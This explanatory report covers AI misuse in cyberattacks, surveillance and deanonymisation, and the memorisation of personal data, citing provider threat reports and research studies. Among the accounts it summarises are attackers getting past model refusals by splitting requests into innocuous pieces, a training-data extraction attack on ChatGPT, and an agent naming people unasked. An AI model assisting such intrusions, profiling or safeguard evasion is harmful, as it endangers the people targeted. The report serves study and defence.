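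Investigators other than Anthropic have now reported AI-driven intrusions too. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports that the country confirmed its first five attacks with AI agents in November. Four succeeded, two of them against critical infrastructure. In December, The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026) described an intrusion at an internet provider in which the attackers reached subscriber records and planted hidden access points on three servers within 13 minutes.

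### Malware that calls a model

Most AI-written malware runs like any other malware, without further help from the model. In 2025, however, Google Threat Intelligence Group found malware that contacted a language model while running and used the answer in the attack. The group has since described further examples.

| Malware | What it used a model for | Google's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | Rewriting its own code to avoid detection | Experimental; unable to compromise a network or device in the form found |
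| PROMPTLOCK | Creating ransomware scripts as it ran | Proof of concept |
| PROMPTSTEAL | Producing commands to collect documents and system details | In use by Russian state hackers against Ukraine |
| QUIETVAULT | Searching for secrets with AI tools on the victim's computer | In use in real operations |
| HONESTCUE | Writing code to fetch and run further malware | Probably a proof of concept |
| PROMPTSPY | Operating the screen of an Android phone | Functional malware; no infected apps found on Google Play |

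Malware that obtains new code or commands during an attack contains less fixed code for security software to recognise. It can also respond to what it finds on a device. But a program that relies on a model running elsewhere needs an internet connection and working access to that model. Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind several of these programs. PROMPTSTEAL used an open-weight model through Hugging Face's online service, probably with stolen access tokens. Malware that uses an open-weight model can therefore still depend on a provider if the attacker does not run the model locally.

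These examples show that the method works, but not that it is common or better than ordinary malware. In February 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group still saw no sign that such experiments had fundamentally changed the threat. Attackers also used models for simpler tasks, such as padding malware with harmless code to disguise its purpose. One program that Google linked to suspected Russian activity checked the computer's daylight-saving setting in 32 places. Such repetition can hide malicious code, but it can also help an analyst recognise code written by a model.

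### A criminal zero-day exploit

A zero-day exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw the maker does not know about, so no fix exists when attackers start using it. In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed attackers had developed with AI. Several well-known criminal groups were planning to use it on a large scale.

The exploit bypassed the second login step in a popular tool for managing computer systems, but an attacker still needed a valid password. Google alerted the tool's maker and said its discovery may have prevented the attack, so there is no known harm.

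Google had high confidence that a model had helped both to find the flaw and to write the exploit, though it did not believe the model was Gemini. The code had unusually thorough explanations, a textbook style and an invented severity score. These are good signs that a model wrote the code, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and then asked a model to write the exploit. Google also argued that the flaw was a mistake in the program's logic, which leading models are good at spotting and traditional scanning tools often miss. This makes it plausible that a model found the flaw but does not prove it.

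Anthropic has more direct evidence of models searching for unknown flaws, because it could watch the work on its own service. Chinese-speaking operators, at least two of them undergraduates, had Claude examine security products and network equipment around the clock. One automated workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. In their own test laboratory, the operators confirmed several flaws in a major security product. An activist hacker also used Claude to develop an exploit for an undocumented flaw in website software, and the exploit worked against at least four sites.

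### An attack without a person in the loop

Google's assessment of AI agents changed quickly during 2026. *Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that, as of April, the company had not yet widely observed large-scale attacks that agents ran on their own. By September, ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* was reporting a case in which attackers used agents to take over a cloud system, then plan, build and run a mass theft of login details, all in under six hours.

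In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group announced that AI-driven attacks had crossed "a significant threshold". *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that the group's analysts had found what they believed was the first intrusion that AI ran from start to finish. Russian-speaking hackers had built a system that studied newly published software patches, worked out which flaws they fixed, and attacked computers that had not yet been patched. Data on the attackers' server suggested that the targets were French media, entertainment and education websites.

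People built the system and gave it access to AI models, but reportedly nobody directed it during the intrusion. In the 2025 espionage campaign, by contrast, people approved each major stage. Attackers have long raced to exploit flaws after a fix is released, but this degree of automation was new. The system left plenty of evidence behind because its makers had favoured speed over stealth.

More automation does not always mean more successful attacks. After the developers of the programming language PHP fixed two flaws in October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most did not work, and AI had probably written them. But Google counted 22 zero-days exploited in August, up from 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. These totals include flaws that people found without AI, and the increase may not last, but defenders did have more unknown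 flaws to deal with.

### What attackers' prompt logs show

Providers see only activity on their own services, but programming agents also leave records on users' computers. In *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, Biasini (2026) reports what he and five colleagues at the security group Cisco Talos learned from a large collection of these records from attackers' machines, covering several companies' tools.

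The attackers used AI mainly to write malicious software, expand criminal operations, and look for flaws in other people's programs. Some of those looking for flaws wanted the rewards companies pay for reporting them. The models' safeguards offered little protection across the products the team examined.

Skill still made a large difference. Beginners could produce working malware, but it had limited functions and they struggled to improve it. Experienced attackers used the same kinds of models to build much more sophisticated tools. The logs come from people who failed to protect or delete them, so they may overrepresent careless attackers. The contrast between beginners and experts in the logs is still useful evidence, because it does not depend on what one provider chose to publish.

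Attackers can also reveal themselves to the provider. In a 2025 case, Google Threat Intelligence Group saw an Iranian state-backed group ask Gemini for help with a script that contained the address of its control server and an encryption key. This helped Google disrupt the attackers' wider campaign.

### New capabilities or cheaper attacks?

In October 2025, OpenAI said it had found no new tactics in the cyber operations it had stopped, and no evidence that its models had given attackers new offensive capabilities. It wrote that attackers were continuing to "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster". Eleven months later, Anthropic went much further, concluding that attackers no longer need to be sophisticated to carry out sophisticated attacks.

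OpenAI based its conclusion on people who used ChatGPT as an adviser and programmer. When the model refused one Russian-speaking malware developer's openly malicious requests, he asked for pieces of code that also had legitimate uses and probably assembled them elsewhere. Some of his requests required detailed knowledge of Windows. OpenAI found nothing in the answers that he could not have obtained from public sources, and did not see its models run any of his tools.

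OpenAI and Anthropic also use different standards of novelty. OpenAI asked whether a model had provided something unavailable elsewhere, so an agent that copies a database with well-known tools would add nothing new. Anthropic asked what a particular person or group could now accomplish. By that standard, the same agent greatly helps someone who has never learned to use those tools, even if the instructions have been online for years.

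There is strong evidence that attack methods remain familiar. The 2025 espionage group used mostly standard tools, and fewer than 2.5% of the AI-assisted actions in Anthropic and Verizon's data involved uncommon techniques. There is also strong evidence that attacks need less labour. One criminal attacked 17 organisations in a month, and agents did nearly all the work of collecting login tokens from more than 40 organisations. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw a North Korean group send thousands of repetitive requests to analyse known flaws and test exploits, a workload that Google considered impractical without AI.

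Anthropic's claim about skill has weaker support. State intelligence services probably already had capable hackers. One of the Chinese students had interned at a security company and was applying for a job in offensive hacking. These people were less sophisticated than a large state team, but they were not novices. Better examples are the criminals who used agents to make sense of systems that the criminals themselves did not understand, and the people with few technical skills who, according to Anthropic, used Claude to develop ransomware.

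Talos found that skill largely determined what attackers achieved with AI. In the data on banned accounts, Guru and colleagues found only a weak correlation of 0.28 between an actor's technical skill and the rest of the risk score, so skill accounted for about 8% of the variation. These findings are compatible because the risk score measures how concerning the activity looks, including its possible impact, while Talos looked at the quality of what people built. A beginner can ask an agent to do something very dangerous and still end up with a poor result.

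Timing also explains part of the disagreement. OpenAI's cases came before most of the agent-led attacks that Anthropic and Google reported in 2026, and models improved greatly in between. The activity that Anthropic described did not involve its most capable cyber models, which it restricts. OpenAI's October 2025 conclusion may have been right about the accounts the company examined, but it is not a good indication of what attackers could do a year later.

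Finding zero-days comes closest to a new capability by OpenAI's own standard, because a previously unknown flaw is not available from public sources. People have always found such flaws, so AI has not introduced a new kind of attack, but it may let small groups do what used to require rare expertise or a large budget. Anthropic's evidence supports this for trained students and one determined activist. The case for complete beginners is much less certain.

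Familiar defences, such as fixing software flaws quickly, separating networks and requiring a second login step, can still work against familiar attacks, but faster attackers leave less time to use them. A company that checked its security alerts once a day could have missed the entire three-hour takeover of cloud systems in the ShinyHunters case.

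## Gathering information on people and organisations

Intruders and fraudsters have to learn about a target before they can break into its network or write it a convincing message. Much of the information they need is on the open web, scattered across staff pages, job advertisements, forum posts and photo captions. Each fact may be harmless alone, but together they can identify a person or reveal a company's weaknesses.

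A few ordinary facts can be enough to identify someone. Suppose an anonymous forum user lives in a city of one million people and mentions, over several years, that she is a nurse, grew up in Portugal and sings in a choir. If each description fits one resident in a hundred, and the three are unrelated, about one resident fits all of them (1,000,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1). Facts about real people are often related, so the search may leave more candidates. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that postcode, birth date and gender together could single out 87% of Americans.

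The same applies to organisations. Anthropic describes an Iran-linked user who compiled a list of American military personnel from the captions of public photographs. The user combined the list with public data on ship movements to recommend targets among US naval forces. Collected captions can show who serves where, even if each one reveals little.

### From a chatbot's memory to searching agents

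In 2023, Derner and Batistič got ChatGPT to list a bank's IT systems, which it did from its training alone. Two of the five products listed did almost the same job, which suggests the model may partly have listed software that banks commonly buy. An attacker would still have had to check every entry, which was probably most of the work.

An agent can do some of this checking itself by searching the web, opening the results and comparing them. The Chinese-speaking operators who used Claude to look for software flaws also had 13 agents downloading pages on a schedule from public websites, including American military and government sites. Other software summarised and scored the results. Another Iran-linked user built an automated tool that profiled hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora. Anthropic does not say how accurate the profiles were, but even a rough profile can help a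 phisher tailor a message, and an agent can produce one for every name on a list.

### Inferring age, location and income

People often reveal things about themselves without stating them. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a commuter who complains about waiting for a "hook turn", a traffic manoeuvre particularly associated with Melbourne. GPT-4 correctly inferred that the commuter lived there.

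The researchers tested nine models on 520 real Reddit profiles containing 5,814 comments. They had first read the profiles and recorded what they could infer about eight attributes, including age, location, occupation and income. GPT-4's first guess matched their answers 85.5% of the time. It did best on sex (98%) and place of birth (93%), reached 86% on location and 78% on age, and did worst on income (62.5%), for which there were only 40 examples.

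These figures measure agreement with careful human readers, who could be wrong. The test also left out attributes that the readers could not infer with reasonable certainty. GPT-4's 86% accuracy in guessing location therefore does not apply to all Reddit users, many of whom give no clue to where they are.

The saving in labour is easier to establish. The researchers spent about 112 hours labelling the profiles, and estimated that a person takes 240 times as long as a model and costs 100 times as much. At that rate, a model would do the same work in about 28 minutes.

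Removing explicit details gave only partial protection. After a commercial tool deleted the place names and other identifying terms it detected, GPT-4 still inferred the right location about 55% of the time, from clues such as regional phrases. Staab and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that steered friendly conversations to learn users' location, age and sex. It inferred 59% of these facts correctly, but GPT-4 also simulated the users, so the result is weak evidence of how much real people would reveal.

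### Matching anonymous accounts to names

Re-identification attaches a name to an anonymous text or account. Researchers judge it by precision, the share of a tool's answers that are correct, and recall, the share of all accounts that it attributes correctly. If a tool examines 100 anonymous accounts, names an owner for 40 of them and is right about 36, its precision is 36/40, or 90%, and its recall is 36/100, or 36%. If it guessed at every account and got 50 right, its recall would rise to 50% but its precision would fall to 50%.

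Lermen and colleagues tested an AI agent on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed the links, names and other direct identifiers, then gave the agent a summary of each user's posts and let it search the web. The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for about a quarter of the users, so its precision was 90% and its recall 67%. Each attempt cost $1 to $4, or roughly $1.50 to $6 per correct identification.

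These users had not hidden their identities, so their posts probably revealed more than those of someone trying to stay anonymous. The researchers accept that most anonymous accounts would be harder to identify. In a more difficult test, they tried to match Reddit users' posts in a general film forum with the same people's posts in smaller film forums, using only what the users had written about films. At 90% precision, recall was 8.5% overall, 3.1% for users who had mentioned only one film in both places, and 48.1% for those who had mentioned ten or more. This suggests that a long posting history is much more revealing, though someone who posts rarely may still be fairly safe.

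Experts could re-identify people long before language models existed. In the 2000s, researchers matched anonymised Netflix ratings to public film reviews. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) repeated a version of this test with 1,000 Netflix users. Given two of a person's ratings, with some of the scores and dates altered, GPT-5 found the right user 79% of the time, compared with 53% for Claude 4.5 and 56% to 60% for the older method. With eight ratings, the models and the older method all scored at least 97%.

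The models' advantage in accuracy was therefore uneven. But specialists had designed the older method for this task, whereas Ko and colleagues gave the models only general instructions in plain language. The same study used an agent to investigate 40 search histories that AOL had released in 2006 without names. The agent made ten identifications that the researchers could confirm from public evidence. The researchers had chosen histories with repeated references to places, jobs or unusual interests, so the 25% rate cannot be generalised to all AOL users.

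An agent may also identify someone without being asked. In a test on constructed records, Claude 4.5 identified the right person in 16 of 20 cases where the user had requested only a harmless analysis. An office worker who asks an agent to summarise anonymous survey answers could therefore receive a report that names the respondents.

*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested newer models on 822 synthetic interviews based on real people who had discussed their work on Reddit and linked to public web pages. The five best set-ups correctly named 47% to 48% of these people. Three open-weight models named 15% to 28% without web search, using what they had learned in training, so blocking search would reduce the risk but not remove it.

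Masking names also gave speakers only limited protection. Wen and Li masked the names in 143 of the interviews whose speaker at least one model had already identified. Average accuracy fell from 75% to 62%, and at least one model still identified the speaker in 85% of these interviews. Replacing revealing details with plausible false ones cut average accuracy to 34%, but the altered text would be of little use to researchers who need accurate interviews.

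The match rate was much lower for real interviews. Wen and Li also searched all 1,250 anonymised interviews that Anthropic had published about people's use of AI, and found 43 matches they could verify, or 3.4%. The people behind the synthetic interviews all had public web pages, which made them easier to find. Wen and Li also had no list of the real speakers' names, so they may have left out correct matches that they could not confirm.

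### Sorting populations for governments

Security services and their contractors have used the same abilities. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account being used to build a commercial platform for monitoring social media users in Iran and the Gulf. The platform sorted people into six groups (urban, clerical, military, youth, diaspora and rural) and estimated their location and political leanings. It also produced briefings in formal Arabic that broke down opinion by Gulf nationality and recommended counterarguments.

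Anthropic linked the work to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean intelligence company. In 2023, the journalism network Forbidden Stories described a company brochure offering similar surveillance, along with fake accounts and phishing. The 2026 platform was still a pilot, and Anthropic found no evidence that anyone had used those later steps against real targets.

Two Iranian units linked to paramilitary and domestic security agencies had gone further. One claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a single year. It used Claude to help analyse 155,216 tweets and picked out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. At ten seconds per tweet, one person would have needed about 54 eight-hour days to read them all.

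One of the two units used Claude to build a browser add-on, disguised as a prayer-times tool, that collected users' identities from social networks. The users had not published this information. Both units fed a central system that kept a person's national identity number, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts in one file, with a tab marked "action". Anthropic does not report what happened to the owners of the 39 accounts.

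Chinese state-linked users mostly had Claude write reports. One operator compiled files on Catholic cardinals, Taiwanese Presbyterians, Tibetan exiles and Falun Gong practitioners, using a template with a section for weaknesses that officials could exploit. A local state security bureau asked for the meeting point and route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. Organisers have to publicise such details so that supporters can attend, but a hostile government can use them to find the marchers.

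In Mali, a consultant apparently working for the state intelligence service used Claude to design a system that monitored about 25 million SIM cards across all three mobile networks. The system could produce a file on any telephone number without a court order. Claude helped write the software but did not analyse the intercepted calls and messages. The system ran models on local computers, so it could keep working after Anthropic banned the consultant.

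### Choosing whom to approach

Profiles can also help an intelligence service decide whom to recruit. Anthropic describes a Chinese government-aligned operation that collected messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. It focused on Uyghur fighters who had joined Syria's new army and people who might have access to them. The operation used Claude to turn the messages into profiles that noted money troubles, separation from family and political disillusionment. It also looked for people with relatives in Xinjiang, the Chinese region where most Uyghurs live, because the authorities there could pressure those relatives.

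The operator spoke no Arabic, but Claude drafted messages in Syrian dialect and translated the replies as they arrived. The operator offered to pay some of the people contacted for information. Claude refused several of the most serious requests, including one for covert interrogation. Anthropic does not say whether anyone agreed to work for the operation. It believes, with low confidence, that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security.

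OpenAI found a less advanced attempt aimed at Americans, which it named "Silver Lining Playbook". A small group of ChatGPT accounts, probably in China, asked about US government offices, the distribution of federal staff by state, and online forums for finance workers. They also asked about individuals, including the past interviews and interests of presenters at the broadcaster Voice of America.

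The users then drafted e-mails from a supposed Hong Kong consulting firm, inviting state officials and policy analysts to give paid advice. In one case, they uploaded screenshots of an American's LinkedIn profile so that ChatGPT could refer to the person's career. OpenAI could not tell whether the users had sent the e-mails, and saw no evidence that anyone had replied. ChatGPT answered the users' factual questions from public sources, and a search engine could probably have supplied much of the information.

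### One person's search tool

Individuals, not just governments, can now build a searchable database of political opponents. The activist hacker who used stolen API keys to run a campaign in spring 2026 also used Claude to build a search tool covering tens of millions of leaked records. These included national health identifiers and information from breaches of the justice system. The hacker combined them with data stolen during the campaign, including about 140,000 records from a political campaign platform, some of which showed people's political opinions.

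The tool matched names, telephone numbers and identity numbers across the leaks. The hacker then published it on the dark web, where anyone could search by name for people associated with the targeted political movement. Anthropic calls this one of the clearest cases it has seen of AI-assisted programming used for "a mass attack on privacy".

Criminals could already trade the separate leaks, but joining them added a new danger. A health identifier alone does not reveal a person's politics, and a party's contact list may not include home addresses. A single entry that contains both party membership and a home address is much more useful to someone who wants to intimidate a party member. Anthropic does not report how many people used the tool or whether anyone was harmed as a result.

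### If the facts were already public

One could reasonably object that a model cannot expose what people have already published. This objection has some force in the "Silver Lining Playbook" case, since the locations of government offices are public. Lermen and colleagues also concede that their agent used the same clues a skilled investigator would notice.

They reply that the effort an investigation took used to protect people, which they call "practical obscurity". Someone could have identified an anonymous account, but few accounts were worth hours of an expert's time. Ko and colleagues make the same point about anonymised records, which were safe mainly because linking them to names took so much work. At a few dollars per attempt, a stalker can afford to investigate one account and a company can investigate thousands.

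Linking an account to a name may also produce new information, even if every clue was public. For example, a person might ask a forum about an illness under an invented name. Once someone identifies the account's owner, that question and everything else the owner has posted there can be linked to a named person.

The objection does not apply to much of the material in the surveillance cases, because leaked health identifiers, intercepted calls and identities taken by a disguised browser add-on were never public.

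It is less clear that lower costs have led governments to watch more people. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said AI was making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient without changing whom governments target. One Chinese religious affairs unit has replaced many teams of analysts with a single office that uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. Anthropic does not say how many the larger unit produced, so the case is good evidence of saved labour but not of wider surveillance. Governments can still use the savings to open files on less prominent people.

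### When the profile is wrong

Language models make it easy to profile many people, but they can also misclassify many, including people who have done nothing to attract attention. Suppose a security service sorts 100,000 social media users, of whom 5,000 oppose the government, with a model that classifies 90% of each group correctly. The model finds 4,500 of the opponents but also marks 9,500 of the other 95,000 users as opponents. Its precision is 4,500/14,000, or 32%, so about two out of three people on the list are not opponents.

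Re-identification has the same problem when most of the people in a search have no match. Lermen and colleagues estimated that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, their method could find about 9% of the matches, with 90% of its identifications correct. To be right that often, it must wrongly name someone for no more than about one in a million of the accounts without a match. They tested 5,000 such accounts, far too few to confirm so low an error rate.

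Wen and Li examined cases in which a model reached the wrong conclusion even though the right person had appeared in its search results. In 81.6% of them, the model named another specific person. The researchers also planted false details, which some models dismissed as transcription errors. This helped those models stay with the right person in the experiment, but it could also keep a model on the wrong one.

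A cautious user can avoid many mistakes by keeping only the answers in which a model expresses high confidence. In six of the set-ups Wen and Li tested, this raised precision from 18–45% to 89–97%. But the labels do not mean the same thing for every model. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 97% of the time when its stated confidence was "very high", but only 44% of the time when it was "high". The platform for monitoring Gulf and Iranian users also attached confidence ratings to its guesses about people's politics, and Anthropic does not report that anyone checked them.

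## Personal data that models memorise or invent

Some of the open-weight models in Wen and Li's interview tests could name a speaker without searching the web, because they had learned enough about that person in training. Models can also repeat personal details from their training text word for word. When a model has learned nothing reliable about someone, it may make up an answer. A model can harm someone by revealing their real address or by inventing a criminal conviction, and these two faults need different remedies.

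### How training text becomes recoverable

A model can complete many of the sentences in its training text using grammar and general knowledge, but these don't help it predict the last four digits of a telephone number. It can predict those digits reliably only if its weights store information about that particular number.

*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) found that GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, had memorised particular passages of its training text. Many researchers had expected such memorisation to be rare, because large models perform almost as well on new text as on their training text, which suggests that they learn general patterns instead of individual pages. But that comparison uses average performance, and GPT-2's average gave little sign of the passages it had memorised.

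A passage is easier to recover when it appears more often in the training text, when the model is larger, and when the model receives more of the surrounding text. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) measured these effects in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, using GPT-Neo, a family of models whose training text is public. They gave each model the beginning of a passage and checked whether it continued with exactly the next 50 tokens. Tokens are words or parts of words, and 50 of them came to about 25 words.

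The models rarely reproduced passages that appeared only a few times, but reproduced them much more often as the number of copies grew. A tenfold increase in model size raised the share of reproduced passages by 19 percentage points. The largest model tested reproduced 33% of the passages when given 50 tokens of context and 65% when given 450. These percentages are far higher than they would be for typical text, because the researchers deliberately chose many repeated passages.

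A switchboard number copied into hundreds of directories is therefore more exposed than a private number on one web page. But a single page can be enough if it repeats the number many times. In the GPT-2 study, the largest version of the model reproduced every tested web link that occurred at least 33 times, although all the repetitions were in one document. Longer prompts also help to extract memorised text, but this is less worrying for privacy, since anyone who can supply 450 tokens of the surrounding text probably has the page already.

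### Measuring memorisation

In the GPT-Neo study, a passage is extractable if the model reproduces it exactly when given the tokens that came just before it in the training text. The model must always choose the most likely next token. For example, if the training text contains "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable with four words of context.

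Chatbots usually pick at random among several likely tokens, so the same question can get different answers. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) therefore measures how likely a passage is to appear within a given number of attempts. If a passage has chance p of appearing in one answer, its chance of appearing at least once in n answers is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.001, that is about 63% for 1,000 answers and 95% for 3,000. The formula assumes the answers are independent and p stays the same. It also doesn't identify which answer is correct.

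Another measure, called exposure, compares the probability a model gives the real text with the probability it gives alternatives. *An Information Bottleneck for Post-hoc Memorization Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) explains that a model tends to give a memorised sequence a much higher probability than similar sequences it has never seen. If a model has memorised someone's real telephone number, for example, that number should get a much higher probability than random numbers of the same length.

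A model can produce correct personal data without having memorised it. If a company's e-mail addresses all follow the pattern firstname.lastname, a model may correctly guess an employee's address without having seen it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) estimated how often such predictability produces a match in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*. They compared 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training text of OLMo 2 32B, an open model, with 5,000 similar passages published too late to be included.

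The model reproduced the last ten tokens of 7.54% of the training passages. The estimated rate for text it could not have memorised was 1.84%, so predictability could explain about a quarter of the apparent memorisation. For 50-token endings, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. Many personal details are only a few tokens long, so studies that count matching names or addresses without such a comparison can overstate memorisation.

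### What GPT-2 and ChatGPT revealed

The GPT-2 researchers examined 1,800 pieces of the model's output and confirmed that 604 contained memorised text. Of these, 46 included the names of individuals outside national and international news. Another 32 contained contact details, half for businesses and half for private individuals. One output gave a person's full name, postal address, e-mail address, telephone number and fax number.

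GPT-2's training text came from public web pages, but the researchers pointed out that people share information for a particular purpose. The person with the fax number had published it as a contact for a software project, but a chatbot might give it to someone who had asked about something else. GPT-2 also reproduced some text that the owners had since removed from the web.

Derner and Batistič obtained no private personal data from ChatGPT in early 2023. Later that year, however, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues spent $200 on queries to GPT-3.5, the model then behind the free version, and recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages of training text (*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, 2023). The passages included personal details of dozens of people.

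In a sample of 15,000 outputs from an attack designed to make ChatGPT reveal training text, 16.9% contained memorised personal information. Of the outputs that appeared to contain personal information, 85.8% contained genuine details. These rates do not apply to ordinary ChatGPT answers. The researchers told OpenAI about the flaw and waited 90 days before publishing. They knew of no other commercial model that it affected.

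In a further test, the researchers gave ChatGPT all but the last 50 tokens of each of 1,000 long passages it was known to have memorised. It completed 3.5% of them exactly, while a related model with less training as a conversational assistant completed 75%. That training had probably made ChatGPT less likely to recite the passages without removing them from its weights, which would explain why ordinary questions had missed the problem.

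### Memorisation in newer models

More recent studies also find memorised text. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates that models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of the sequences in their training text. The estimates differ partly because researchers chose different models and methods.

Cooper and colleagues showed that the measured amount of memorised text depends on what counts as recoverable. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on *The Da Vinci Code*, which was in its training text, and compared the results with a later book by the same author. By this comparison, the model had memorised 68.5% of the novel, but only 12.3% was in passages that someone could expect to obtain word for word within 100,000 attempts.

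Some of the remaining passages had a probability near 10⁻²¹ of appearing in a single answer. At a thousand attempts a second, it would take nearly seven times the age of the universe to have a 95% chance of seeing such a passage. The model's weights still hold evidence of the text, but nobody could recover it just by repeating the question.

Commercial models are harder to study because their providers keep the training text secret and change the services. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) tested four of them, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and presents its measurements as a loose lower bound on what the models had memorised of particular books.

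Books and encyclopaedia articles are a poor substitute for personal data in memorisation tests, because a bestseller may appear online in many copies, whereas a private address may appear once. Wen and Li's tests without web search are more relevant to privacy, but they measured whether models recognised people, not whether models recited their contact details. The evidence that newer models memorise text is therefore much stronger than the evidence about how often they disclose private information.

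### Removing personal data

Developers can reduce the risk by removing duplicate pages and personal details before training, but models still memorise some text. The GPT-Neo models could reproduce passages that appeared only a few times in their training text, and GPT-2 memorised some passages even though OpenAI had removed duplicate pages. Automatic filters also miss personal details in unusual formats. If they delete too much, the model may lose useful public information, such as a hospital's telephone number or the name of a court official.

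An output filter checks an answer before the user sees it. It can block a known telephone number without changing the model, so it is quick to install. But an exact-match filter misses near-copies, and blocking a person's name can prevent answers about everyone else with that name. Output filters also offer no protection when someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer.

The aim of unlearning is to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain text. The surest way is to train a new model without that text, but this means repeating all of pre-training. Methods that need less computation adjust the existing weights, but they risk damaging related knowledge because a model does not store each person's details separately.

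It is also hard to confirm that unlearning has worked. ChatGPT failed to complete passages that a related model could still recite, which shows that a model's failure to reproduce text is weak evidence that the text has been deleted. Researchers can test more questions and measure probabilities directly, but Cooper and colleagues caution that a negative result applies only to the method used. A provider that can no longer find someone's address in a model therefore cannot be sure the address is gone.

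### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what a model can learn from any one training example. It compares two training runs that are identical except that one includes a particular example and the other leaves it out. For every possible set of results S, the method must satisfy

P(result in S with the example) ≤ e^ε × P(result in S without it) + δ

and the same condition with the two runs reversed. The number ε (epsilon) sets how much one example may change the probability of any result. A smaller ε gives stronger privacy, and with both ε and δ at zero, the example could make no difference at all. The second number, δ (delta), is a tiny allowance for exceptions.

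Google trained *VaultGemma* (2025), a one-billion-parameter model, with differential privacy from the start. At each step, the training software limited the influence of every example and added random noise. The privacy guarantee has an ε of at most 2, so one example can multiply the probability of a result by no more than e², or about 7.4, apart from a small allowance, δ, of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

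Suppose a model that had never seen a certain ten-digit telephone number would produce it in one of every ten billion answers. If the number appeared in one training example, the guarantee would limit that rate to about 8.5 in ten billion, so an attacker would gain almost nothing by asking for it.

The guarantee weakens quickly when information is repeated. Each of VaultGemma's examples is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, and copies count as separate examples. Some documents could enter the training mixture up to seven times. With seven copies, the permitted factor rises from e² to e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million, and the allowance for exceptions grows too. These are worst-case limits, and a model may reveal much less in practice. Google tested roughly a million training passages and detected no memorisation in VaultGemma, but found some in every ordinary Gemma model it compared.

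This protection makes models much less capable. VaultGemma answered 11% of the questions in TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, compared with 40% for Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of similar size. Google says VaultGemma performs like ordinary models from about five years earlier. Gemma 3 also benefited from a newer training method, so differential privacy may not explain the whole gap.

Training with differential privacy can also make a model invent more. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) trained versions of an older model, GPT-J, on new Wikipedia articles and asked them to write about the same topics. For articles on AI, an automated checker found support for 37.7% of the claims from the version trained without differential privacy, 33.8% with a privacy setting of ε = 16 and 31.6% with the stricter ε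 = 8. When the researchers averaged results by topic, the first drop could have been due to chance, but human reviewers also found more unsupported claims in a private version.

The researchers found that the added noise spreads probability across more possible next tokens, including wrong ones. A model prevented from learning a rare fact may therefore produce a false one instead of omitting it. The experiment covered science and AI topics and did not measure false claims about people, but it suggests that a defence against disclosing private facts could make invented ones more common.

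### False statements about real people

A language model writes a biography much as it writes a story, by choosing likely words, so it can combine true details about one person with events from someone else's life. In 2020, researchers saw GPT-2 write about the real murder of a woman in 2013 and falsely attribute it to one of the victims of a real nightclub shooting in Orlando in 2016.

Chatbots can mix invented claims about a person with accurate details. In March 2025, the Austrian privacy group noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority on behalf of a man who had asked ChatGPT about himself. The chatbot replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third, and received a 21-year prison sentence. None of this had happened, but the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. A neighbour or employer who recognised those details would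 have had more reason to believe the rest.

OpenAI had by then added web search to ChatGPT, and noyb said the chatbot no longer described the man as a murderer. Search can supply better information, but the underlying model might still produce the false story without it. The model has no entry for the man that an engineer can correct. Deleting a source document may not help either, because the false story may never have been in the training text.

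Testing cannot easily rule out that a model will repeat a false accusation. If the accusation appears in one of every thousand answers about someone, a provider that checks ten answers has about a 1% chance of seeing it. If a thousand people ask, there is about a 63% chance that at least one will see it. Few people would ask about a private individual, but those who do may be the neighbours and employers whose opinion matters to that person.

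The most reliable immediate remedy may be for the provider to stop the chatbot from answering questions about a named person, but this would also block accurate information and affect other people with the same name. The provider could instead instruct the model to answer only from reliable web pages. This is less drastic, but the model can still misread a page or confuse two people.

### European data protection law

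The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about an identifiable living person, whether it is true or false. Organisations need a legal basis for using such information, must tell people what they do with it, and must keep it accurate. People can ask for corrections or deletion and, in some circumstances, object to its use. Norway applies the same rules, and noyb argued that the murder story broke the accuracy requirement and that a general warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes does not excuse a false accusation.

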